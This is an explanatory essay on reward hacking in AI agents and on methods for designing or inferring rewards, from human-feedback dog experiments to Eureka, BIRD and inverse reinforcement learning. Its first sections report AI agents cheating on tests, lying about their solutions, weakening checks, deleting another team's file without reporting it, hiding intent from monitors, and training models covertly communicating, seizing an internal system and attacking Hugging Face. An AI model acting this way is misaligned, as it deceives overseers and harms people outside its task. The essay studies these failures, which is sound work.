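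Models aren't always so open about cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five attempted to cheat. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and most didn't admit to it when asked.

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the company Gray Swan. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without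 reporting this.

A model that rarely cheats on a test may cheat more often elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, on a task where Anthropic's Fable models often cheated. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If a model can recognise a test without being told, the test will underestimate how often it cheats. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 had lied about some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

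Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR tried to estimate the longest software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026, could complete. The Decoder reports that the estimate was either 11 hours or far more than 16 hours. METR had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model on the same set-up, and didn't consider either figure a robust measure of its ability. The company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at another coding test. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

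Serious cases also occur in everyday use, but less often. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports OpenAI's finding that in about 1 in 400 real coding tasks from the company's employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. That figure includes behaviour other than reward hacking, such as uploading private data without permission. The research organisation Transluce looked for coding agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the conversations in one collection as severe.

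Results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two studies in which they generally cheated more, each with one company's models as an exception, and another in which they cheated less. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, but it can also solve more tasks without cheating. Developers also train their models differently, so comparing models doesn't isolate the effect of ability as well as the experiments by Pan and colleagues did.

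### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most of these tests involve one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out what happens when agents can see one another's work. Each agent got a programming task in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

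When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't read it.

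Once the record contained a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid suggests two reasons why agents might copy an accepted cheat. It shows that the system tolerates cheating, and it shows how to cheat. To separate these, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the label told agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. But most agents still copied the cheat, which suggests that the example matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

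The next experiments tested whether the cheating would continue on a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. The habit depended mostly on what was in the conversation. The agents' weights did not change, so this differs from how a dog learns or how a model learns during training.

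Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, but the system didn't label any submission as accepted. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Not all of this was copying, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, without seeing anyone cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

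Warnings from honest agents worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. Vaid recommends running hidden tests and getting warnings to the team before accepting any work. The experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often agents copy cheats in real teams.

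Something similar happened in a team of 100 agents at Google DeepMind, without anyone planting a cheat. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 of 71 problems honestly when one found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader. The method spread through their shared library, and they cleared the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents objected. They checked the fakes, warned others and filed complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating.

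### From cheating to other misconduct

A language model that learns to cheat for reward can start behaving worse in other ways, whereas a dog that learns to bark for treats doesn't thereby learn to bite. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study in which, according to The Decoder, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imaginary criminals. Deception and sabotage of safety research rose sharply. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in ordinary chats but not in more complex tasks.

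The researchers think the model had learned in pretraining that cheating goes with other kinds of bad behaviour, so training that strengthened the cheating strengthened the rest too. To test this, they changed the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes their hypothesis that this breaks the link, because a model that cheats with permission isn't doing anything wrong. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the change removed almost all of the blatant misconduct, and Anthropic now uses the method to train Claude.

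This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to stop the cheating from spreading to other behaviour, but the model may still cheat on the tasks themselves. In Vaid's experiments, a hint of permission made cheating much more common. Rogero adds that nobody fully understands why inoculation works and that later research has found gaps in it. The original study also gave the model hints about cheating, so it doesn't show how often a model would discover the cheats by itself and then change in the same way.

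### Does a fixed objective end in catastrophe?

A boat that circles in a lagoon does no harm outside its game. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the results would be much worse with a sufficiently capable agent. Their argument covers fixed objectives that judge only outcomes, not the actions that produced them. In one of their examples, an agent runs the software of an electricity grid and earns reward when there are few outages and the software passes safety simulations. Most outages occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and equipment shuts itself down, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This reduces the number of outages but raises the risk of a huge blackout.

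A clumsy agent couldn't do this, because it wouldn't understand the grid well enough to get its changes approved. Marklund and colleagues therefore define catastrophe by comparison with an agent that knows nothing, whose random actions achieve little but do little damage. In their model, an agent very good at pursuing the wrong objective does worse than the agent that knows nothing.

To show that the objective will be wrong, they calculate how much information a designer would have to supply. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and safe ones make up a share s of the total. The outcomes fall into L groups, and the agent will be able to reach only one of these groups. The designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick whatever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward, so the designer needs a safe outcome at the top of nearly every group. If the agent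 is to end up safe with probability at least v, where v is greater than s, the designer has to supply at least

L × [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about what people want. With s at 1% and v at 50%, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. A million groups would then need 2.3 million bits.

That is less than 300 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph. Whether the formula gives an alarming result depends on the numbers put into it. Marklund and colleagues think that describing one safe outcome in realistic detail could take terabytes, and that the designer might have to do this for millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are rough illustrations, not measurements.

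The proof also assumes that the agent learns nothing about other outcomes from knowing whether one is good. But people's wishes about different outcomes are related, since anyone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will dislike one on Tuesday. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but not between them. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach the most reachable cluster. If the agent could nearly always reach some broad cluster, such as "the grid runs much as it does today", the bound would be small. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would stay large, but their argument assumes that the outcomes within a cluster are all reachable under the same conditions.

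The agent must also maximise the proxy as well as possible. A trained model may not do this, and developers can deliberately prevent it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about what people want allows some proxy to improve on random behaviour, provided that the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' law. Their agent maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting policy. The barking table uses this rule with a factor of e^λ per treat, and the dog did best when the factor was about 3. Developers of language models often use a similar penalty to keep a model close to its pretrained version, or stop training early. However, limiting an agent in these ways can also limit how much good it does.

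Developers can also patch a reward when they see it fail, as the trainer did by waiting for a minute of silence. Marklund and colleagues agree that a patch can usually rule out any particular failure, but they say there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Tests that are harder to exploit have reduced cheating. But when the developers of the Qwen models blocked some of the commands that agents had used to find answers online, the agents tried other commands.

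In a more serious case in 2026, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software system for over two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to take control of it. OpenAI learned of this only when the system crashed in early July. The company fixed the weaknesses and continued the training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards they gained access to the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to a test.

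*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several ways to detect cheating in programming tasks. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added very little. Using such a monitor as part of the reward is riskier, because the monitor can become another proxy for what the trainer wants. When Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model in training for reasoning about cheating, after heavy training it still cheated but no longer wrote down that it meant to.

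These methods clearly reduce the harm from today's models, whose failures people can usually notice and correct. They have not been enough to refute the argument about much more capable agents, which might do irreversible damage before anyone fixed the fault. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its pre-release checks had failed to reveal severe misconduct in one of its models. It has since added tests for that behaviour and begun removing training tasks that reward it, but says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

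## Can human feedback or AI-written code supply a better reward?

The owner who gave the yard dog a treat for every step towards the door ended up with a dog that paced. A person who watches the dog and decides each treat on the spot might do better than a fixed rule, because they can see the pacing and stop rewarding it.

### Thirty-six out of thirty-nine

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested how people reward a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a three-by-three grid of garden tiles, from the bottom left corner to the house at the top right. It had to walk up the left side and along the top to avoid the flowerbed, which covered the other four tiles.

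Forty people took part online, but one person's data was lost to a technical error. On each of 24 trials, a different dog took a single step, and the participant responded with a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The trials covered every possible step from every tile, so each participant's answers formed a complete reward function for the garden.

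In 36 of the 39 cases, that reward function contained a positive reward cycle. Some of these cycles crossed the flowerbeds, so a dog would be scolded on each round. The researchers asked participants whether a dog would prefer, say, two scoldings and four praises to nothing, and counted such a cycle only if the participant's answers implied that it was worthwhile for the dog. One cycle followed the path for three correct steps and then cut back to the start through the flowers. With each response scored from −1 to 1, a dog would earn an average of 1.20 per round.

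Most participants followed one of two strategies. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, whichever way it was walking, so it could have collected treats by going back and forth.

Participants may have seen a biscuit as payment but praise as information, and mixing the two on one slider could have confused the result. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half could use only physical responses (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and half only scolding and praise. The loops appeared in 36 of 40 cases with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the verbal one.

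### Payment or message

Whether such a loop causes trouble depends on what the dog takes a treat to be. If a treat is a quantity to collect, the dog learns the value of a step as usual, with the person's feedback f as the reward:

Q(s, a) = f₁ + max (γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …)

where "max" means that the dog behaves afterwards in whatever way earns the most feedback. A dog like this will pace if pacing pays.

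A treat can also be a message that the last step was right. The dog then assumes that the person has some target policy π* in mind, and uses the feedback to work out which one. By Bayes' rule,

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

The first factor on the right is how likely the dog thought that policy was before the lesson. Each later factor is the chance that a person with that policy in mind would have given that feedback for that step. Ho and colleagues call this kind of learner action-signalling.

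Suppose the yard dog is on tile 2 and thinks left and right are equally likely to be correct. It assumes that its owner gives a treat for 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones. It steps right and gets a treat, so the probability that right is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.9. After a second treat for the same step, it is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The dog has no reason to step back and earn the treat again, because it would learn almost nothing from a third. It therefore uses the treats to find its way home, whereas the reward-maximising dog paced back and forth to collect them.

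### Teachers who didn't change course

In the first experiments each dog took one step and vanished, so nobody saw a dog walk a loop. Ho and colleagues next had 37 people each train a single dog over eight "game days". The dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of the feedback, though every participant thought it was responding. On the last day it walked the loop through the flowerbeds, and participants' feedback for the loop still added up to 0.67 on average. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog first walked the path perfectly for seven days in a row. By then people were still rewarding the steps along the way, but had reduced those rewards enough that the loop's average total, 0.19, was no longer clearly above zero.

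The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Of the six kinds of dog, two were action-signalling learners. The other four maximised reward, either by Q-learning or by planning with a map of the garden, and began with either neutral or optimistic expectations. Participants had ten game days, and the researchers told them that their bonus depended on how well the dog did alone afterwards.

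People taught all six kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling dogs reliably went into the house. The reward-maximising dogs tended to walk up and down the path collecting treats. Participants could see this, but they lowered their rewards for the intermediate steps no more than they did for the other dogs. In one of the experiments, they gave larger rewards to the planners, which were the best at exploiting the rewards. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without muddying a white carpet.

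All six kinds of dog learned the task from a simulated teacher, so the task itself was not too hard. Unlike the human teachers, the simulated one gave a large reward for reaching the house and mild punishments for walking backwards or entering the flowerbeds.

The experiments involved no real dogs or children, so none of this shows how a real dog interprets a treat. Ho and colleagues suspect that dogs and children understand rewards partly as messages, since owners and parents manage to teach them. A real dog also gets tired and full, which would make pacing less attractive. And a treat can't be purely a message, because then owners could just as well use a shock to mean "correct".

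### The easiest student to teach

Chuang and colleagues asked which learner suits human teachers best. They used the yard of four tiles, where the dog starts beside the door and must learn the way home from every tile. They recruited 791 people online and excluded 42. Each person trained three dogs for up to 40 steps each. A "brain scanner" showed the dog's current values, and for half of the groups it also showed how each possible response would change them.

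The researchers proved that a perfect teacher needs the same number of steps, about 11 on average, for every learner they tested, so any differences in success came from the human teachers.

| Learner | Dogs taught, with preview | Dogs taught, without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
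| Action-signalling, adds up feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Action-signalling, averages feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People did best with a dog that cared only about the next reward, but they still failed about half the time. Successful training took 21 to 25 steps. The preview saved a few steps but did not significantly change how many dogs they taught.

The action-signalling learners did much worse here than in the garden, probably because a teacher in the yard has to lure the dog away from the door and then reverse course. Suppose the dog has had two treats worth 1 for going left on tile 3, and the teacher now punishes that move with −1. The Q-learning dogs had a learning rate of 0.9, so with γ at 0 the value of going left drops at once from 0.99 to −0.80, and going right, still at 0, looks better. A dog that adds up or averages all its feedback needs three punishments before the value of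 going left falls below 0. Two other differences from the garden are that the action-signalling dogs here used a simpler rule, and that the researchers excluded 203 dogs that had learned faster than the optimal average, which they attributed mostly to luck.

Both studies found that people have trouble with a learner that looks far ahead. People judge the immediate step and expect the learner to do the same.

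### Programs built for this kind of teacher

Two earlier methods start from that expectation. In 2008 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The program trains a model, H(s, a), to predict how much the person will approve of each action in each state, then picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future approval, so like the dog with γ = 0, it has no reason to pace. People respond a little late, so TAMER spreads each signal over recent actions. People used TAMER to teach a program to play passable Tetris within a few games, but programs that learned from the score over many more games eventually played far better.

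In 2017 James MacGlashan and colleagues found that people gave a virtual dog more positive feedback for the same performance if it had done worse before than if it had done better. TAMER assumes instead that a person's approval of an action stays the same. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), therefore treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action was than the learner's usual behaviour. It replaces the reward in REINFORCE's policy gradient with this feedback.

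When a dog nearly always sits on command, the advantage of sitting is about 0, because its trainer now expects it. If the trainer stops praising the dog for sitting, the feedback is 0 and the policy doesn't change. In TAMER, the same silence would gradually lower the predicted approval for sitting.

A person who judges single actions has to know which action is right. Barto's film critic only had to judge the result, but a dog with γ at 0 learns nothing about tiles 1 to 3 from a treat at the door. There are also too many steps to judge. A simulated robot may practise for a million steps, and a person who judged one per second without sleeping would need more than 11 days.

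### Writing the reward as code

Instead, engineers usually write a reward function, which a computer can apply to any number of steps. For a robot arm that has to lift a cube, the function might add up points for moving the gripper near the cube, raising the cube and holding it still. The engineer trains a policy on each version of the code, watches how the robot behaves and revises the code.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Serena Booth and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that a reward can be overfitted to one learning algorithm or its settings, so that it works well with those and badly with others. They saw the same overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards. In the yard, for example, an owner might test a bonus of 0.2 for each step to the right only on a dog with γ at 0.9. The owner would not find out that the same bonus makes a dog with γ at 0.99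 pace.

The experts also tended to set rewards by judging how good each action was in each state, compared with the others. But their agents maximised the total reward over time, so some of the rewards described the wrong task. The online volunteers in the garden had made much the same mistake.

### Giving the loop to a language model

In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and revises reward functions. The model reads a task description and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy performs the task best. It then shows the model how each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

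Trying several candidate rewards matters because a plausible one can be useless. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round in which a model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the resulting policies ranged from one that never succeeded to one that succeeded 89% of the time.

Eureka needs two measures of success. The agent learns from the reward R, and the designer judges the trained policy by a separate score F. The search looks for

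R* = the R that maximises F(policy trained on R)

For the yard dog, F could be the share of evenings on which the dog gets indoors within ten moves. F can be much simpler than R, since no agent has to learn from it step by step. But if F leaves something out, the search won't favor reward functions that include it.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that walks up to a package, stands behind it and pushes it gently to a target. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package to the target, which counted as a success. Their own system splits the instruction into steps and has a vision-language model score each step from recordings of the trained robot. At one stage, the robot was pushing the package with its chest. The model detected that the hands were barely touching the package, and rewrote the reward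 for moving it to be proportional to the contact from whichever hand was touching it less.

| Four humanoid tasks | Followed the instructions (0 to 1) | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards written by people | 0.25 | 8% |
| Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 42% |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.70 | 42% |

The scores in the middle column came from another vision-language model, not from people. If the two models fail to detect the same faults, the gain is smaller than it seems.

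### Thirty ideas, four that clearly helped

By 2026 there were many such systems, each with its own simulators, models and training budgets, so it was hard to tell which ideas had produced the gains. That year *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs different methods in a common framework. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards in the main comparison, and most methods trained 40 policies per search.

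The researchers switched on 30 design choices one at a time in existing methods and measured the effect on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, rather than the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking the candidate rewards by how often their policies succeeded at the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work

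The other 26 had small or uncertain effects. They included giving the model tips on reward design, showing it the simulator's source code and keeping a population of 16 surviving rewards. Some may still help in the right combination. REvolve, which breeds rewards in separate populations, did best overall among the six published methods tested, but adding two such populations to other methods brought no clear benefit.

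The team then tried 24 combinations of simple choices on four tasks and stopped when one was well ahead of the method they had started from. That combination and a variant of it took the top two places across all 21 tasks, even when the researchers excluded the tasks used in development. A small search therefore found a better method than years of clever ideas had, at least for simulated robots with one model writing the code.

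Successive rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of terms it already had. Revision also didn't bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' own. In 40 combinations of method and task, the distance between the two fell significantly in one and rose in 10. Closeness didn't predict success either, so quite different rewards can evidently train equally successful policies.

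### High scores and strange gaits

Two of the researchers also watched 257 recordings and rated whether the robot had done the task and whether it had done it naturally. They knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each recording.

Among 67 policies for a humanoid that had to walk or crawl, nine earned at least three-quarters of the benchmark's own reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some flailed their limbs wildly. To find out whether the training or the benchmark was at fault, the researchers wrote two simple movement routines by hand. One hopped backwards and the other rocked on the spot, and both earned about as much as the trained policies, which showed that the benchmark's reward was hackable.

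In another task, a robot in a simulator had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause a real patient severe pain.

The study had only two raters, and both worked on the benchmark. They agreed fairly well on whether a robot had finished its task (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on whether it looked natural (0.54). The verdict on the humanoids is more reliable than these figures suggest, because few people would describe their flailing as walking. We can't tell from this study how often most people would object to the other robots.

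Human raters are also less reliable when video doesn't show what matters. Their judgments of whether the robot had done its task matched the benchmark score closely for simple arm movements (0.78) but poorly for robots that cared for patients (0.36), partly because a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. A vision-language model has the same problem. For the policies with the highest scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such a model is therefore least reliable when choosing among the top candidates.

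### Better instructions, or better questions

Other proposals from 2026 try to prevent mistakes before they reach a judge. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats a bad reward as a bug to fix. After a short training run, a program checks for warning signs, such as an agent that earns a lot of reward but completes fewer than 20% of its tasks, and sends the language model a likely diagnosis. In a grid world where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% with no extra rewards to 97.6% with this method.

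Much of that gain may have come from the list of common mistakes rather than the diagnosis. When the researchers gave the model the same list before its first attempt, diagnosis and revision brought no statistically reliable improvement in any of six comparisons. The method also needs a clear signal of success, and on running tasks without one, the original checks raised false alarms.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, found that a fuller description of the goal often doesn't solve the problem. They gave a language model an extremely detailed description of the reward they had in mind, and the code it wrote was often no closer to that reward than code it wrote with no description.

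Their alternative is to ask for choices between outcomes. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, two language models discuss what should count, such as critical cases and the strictness of the rules, and write code to measure it. The system then invents pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two of these measures and asks which is better, for example fewer critical cases under a long lockdown or more cases under looser rules. It uses the answers to work out how much weight each measure should get. It never has to run a policy, which is useful when a bad one could harm people. In tests on simulated lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway driving, the resulting rewards were closer to the intended ones than rewards a model wrote directly. But the answers in these tests came from a formula or a language model, and real people may find invented outcomes harder to compare.

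*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) starts with a person listing objectives and asking why each one matters. Someone who wants a taxi to avoid traffic probably wants a short trip, so the reward should measure the trip's duration. The person then says which measurements cause which others, so that an algorithm can pick the cheapest set that covers them all. Finally, the person answers "would you rather" questions that set the weights.

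Each question cuts the range of possible weights roughly in half. Suppose a dog owner would wait somewhere between 0 and 8 minutes longer for the dog to come home if that saved one bark. The first question is whether saving a bark is worth 4 minutes. If the answer is no, the next question is about 2 minutes, and after ten questions the range is less than half a second wide. Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict one another, because every question is about a value in the remaining range. For the same reason, the procedure can't detect a mistake. If the true figure is 3 minutes and the owner wrongly says yes to the first question, later truthful answers will all push the estimate towards 4. The framework has not yet been tested in experiments.

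| Method | What a person still has to know or judge |
|---|---|
| TAMER and COACH | Which action is right in each situation |
| Eureka | How to score success so that nothing important is left out |
| Lee and colleagues | How the task should be done, in words, and whether a video can show it |
| *When LLM Reward Design Fails* | What counts as success, and which events in the task matter |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Which of two imagined outcomes is better, or a written account of the aims |
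| Shi and Knox | The objectives, what causes what, and the answer to every trade-off |

Eureka and other systems that train a policy for each reward at least give someone a chance to see a robot throwing a package. Choosing the weights in advance avoids the cost and danger of those trials, but it works only for things someone has thought to measure. If nobody lists the force on the patient's arm, no question about it will come up.

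## Can the reward be inferred from behaviour instead of being specified?

A person may drive well without being able to say how many seconds of delay are worth one fewer lane change. Someone who wants a car to drive the same way could record that person and work out which reward function the driving seems to maximise. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses the ordinary problem of finding behaviour that maximises a given reward function.

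Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted machines to learn skills from demonstrations and were also interested in animals. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as the paper's animal examples. A biologist can see where a bee forages but can't observe its reward function. Inferring the reward from behaviour might have helped the Brelands, who never found out whether their pigs dropped the coins because rooting was rewarding in itself.

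An animal's reward also changes during the day. For example, a dog that has just eaten has less reason to walk to its bowl. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) therefore divides a long recording of an animal's behaviour into stretches, each with its own reward function, and lets the reward depend on what the animal has done recently.

### Copying the moves

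A simpler approach is to skip the reward and copy the behaviour with supervised learning, using the expert's moves as labels. Ng and Russell thought inferring the reward was worth the extra work. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes their view that the reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copied policy for a yard of 100 tiles needs 100 entries, and some of them will be wrong if the owner builds a wall across the yard. A reward of 1 for going through the door will still be correct after the wall is built.

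Copying also gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose a program copies a dog's walk, and at each move it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of straying somewhere the dog never went. It has no example to follow there, so it stays lost, whereas a learner that has the right reward can work out its own way back. On a walk of 10 moves, the copying program will spend 0.055 moves lost on average. On a walk of 100 moves, it will spend 4.9 moves lost, about 90 times as many. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a proof that the losses from copying can grow with the square of the task's length, and describes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model on example answers as copying of this kind.

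Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared copying an expert's actions with inferring the expert's reward. They used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The copying program repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and otherwise moved at random. The program that inferred a reward came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying program needed.

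### Why does the dog walk home?

Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. Let a₁ stand for whatever the expert does in each state, which in the yard is moving right. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for being in each state. P_a₁ and P_a are tables of the chances that actions a₁ and a lead from one state to another, and I is the identity matrix, in which every state leads back to itself. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R equals R + γP_a₁R + γ²P_a₁²R + …, which is the return the expert will collect from each state. The condition requires the expert's move to lead somewhere at least as valuable as any other move would.

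This version attaches rewards to places, so the yard dog now gets its reward of 1 for being indoors, one step later than before. The values are 0.656, 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9 on tiles 1 to 4, and 1 indoors. From tile 2, moving right leads to a value of 0.81 and moving left to 0.656, so the condition holds there, as it does on the other tiles.

If R is 0 everywhere, all the values are 0 and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true whether the dog walks home, paces or sleeps on tile 1. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, so you can't use it to predict what the dog will do next.

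Other explanations do make predictions. The dog may like the food indoors, dislike the yard, or want to be with its owner, who is in the kitchen. In each case, walking home is the best policy. These explanations predict different behaviour only when the owner moves something. The table shows what a dog on tile 3 would do.

| | Food moves to tile 1 | Owner moves to tile 1 | Both move to tile 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
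| Likes the food | Left | Right | Left |
| Dislikes the yard | Right | Right | Right |
| Wants its owner | Right | Left | Left |
| Copied policy | Right | Right | Right |

If nothing moves, more watching may not help at all. Suppose one dog gets 1 for being indoors, and another gets −1 for each move it starts in the yard and nothing for being indoors. The second dog's return is always ten times the first dog's, minus 10. Walking straight home from tile 1 earns them 0.656 and −3.44. With two wasted moves, they earn 0.531 and −4.69, and if they never go in, 0 and −10. The two rewards rank every policy in the same order, so even the dogs' mistakes can't show which is which. (The second reward is ten times the first plus potential-based shaping, and neither change affects the ranking.)

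### Picking one reward

Ng and Russell's answer was to prefer rewards that make the expert's behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, and that are also small and simple. Their method looks for the R that maximises

Σ [Q(s, a₁) − max Q(s, a)] − λ Σ |R(s)|

where the sums run over the states, "max" picks the best action other than the expert's, and each reward must stay within a fixed limit. The first sum is the margin by which the expert's moves win. The second penalises large rewards, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily.

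In the yard, the inferred rewards depend heavily on λ, even though the dog's behaviour is the same in every case. Each reward lies between −1 and 1. Each unit of dislike for tiles 1, 2, 3 and 4 adds 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 and 0.41 to the total margin, and each unit of liking for the house adds 0.53. The method subtracts λ for each unit of like or dislike, so it includes a reward only if that reward adds more than λ per unit. With λ at 0.1, we infer that the dog dislikes every tile and likes the house. With λ at 1, we infer that it dislikes tiles 1 to 3 and doesn't care about tile 4 or the house. With λ at 1.7, we infer that it dislikes only tile 1, and with λ at 2, that it doesn't care about any of the tiles or the house.

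Abbeel and Ng found a way to manage without the right answer. They described each state by a list of features, such as which lane a car is in, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The return of a policy is then w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + …, where each μ is the discounted total of one feature. Suppose an expert's walks have a total of 6 for path and 2 for grass. The expert's return is 4 if path is worth 1 and grass −1, and 5 if path is worth 0.5 and grass 1. A learner whose totals are also 6 and 2 will match the expert's return in both cases, without knowing which weights are right.

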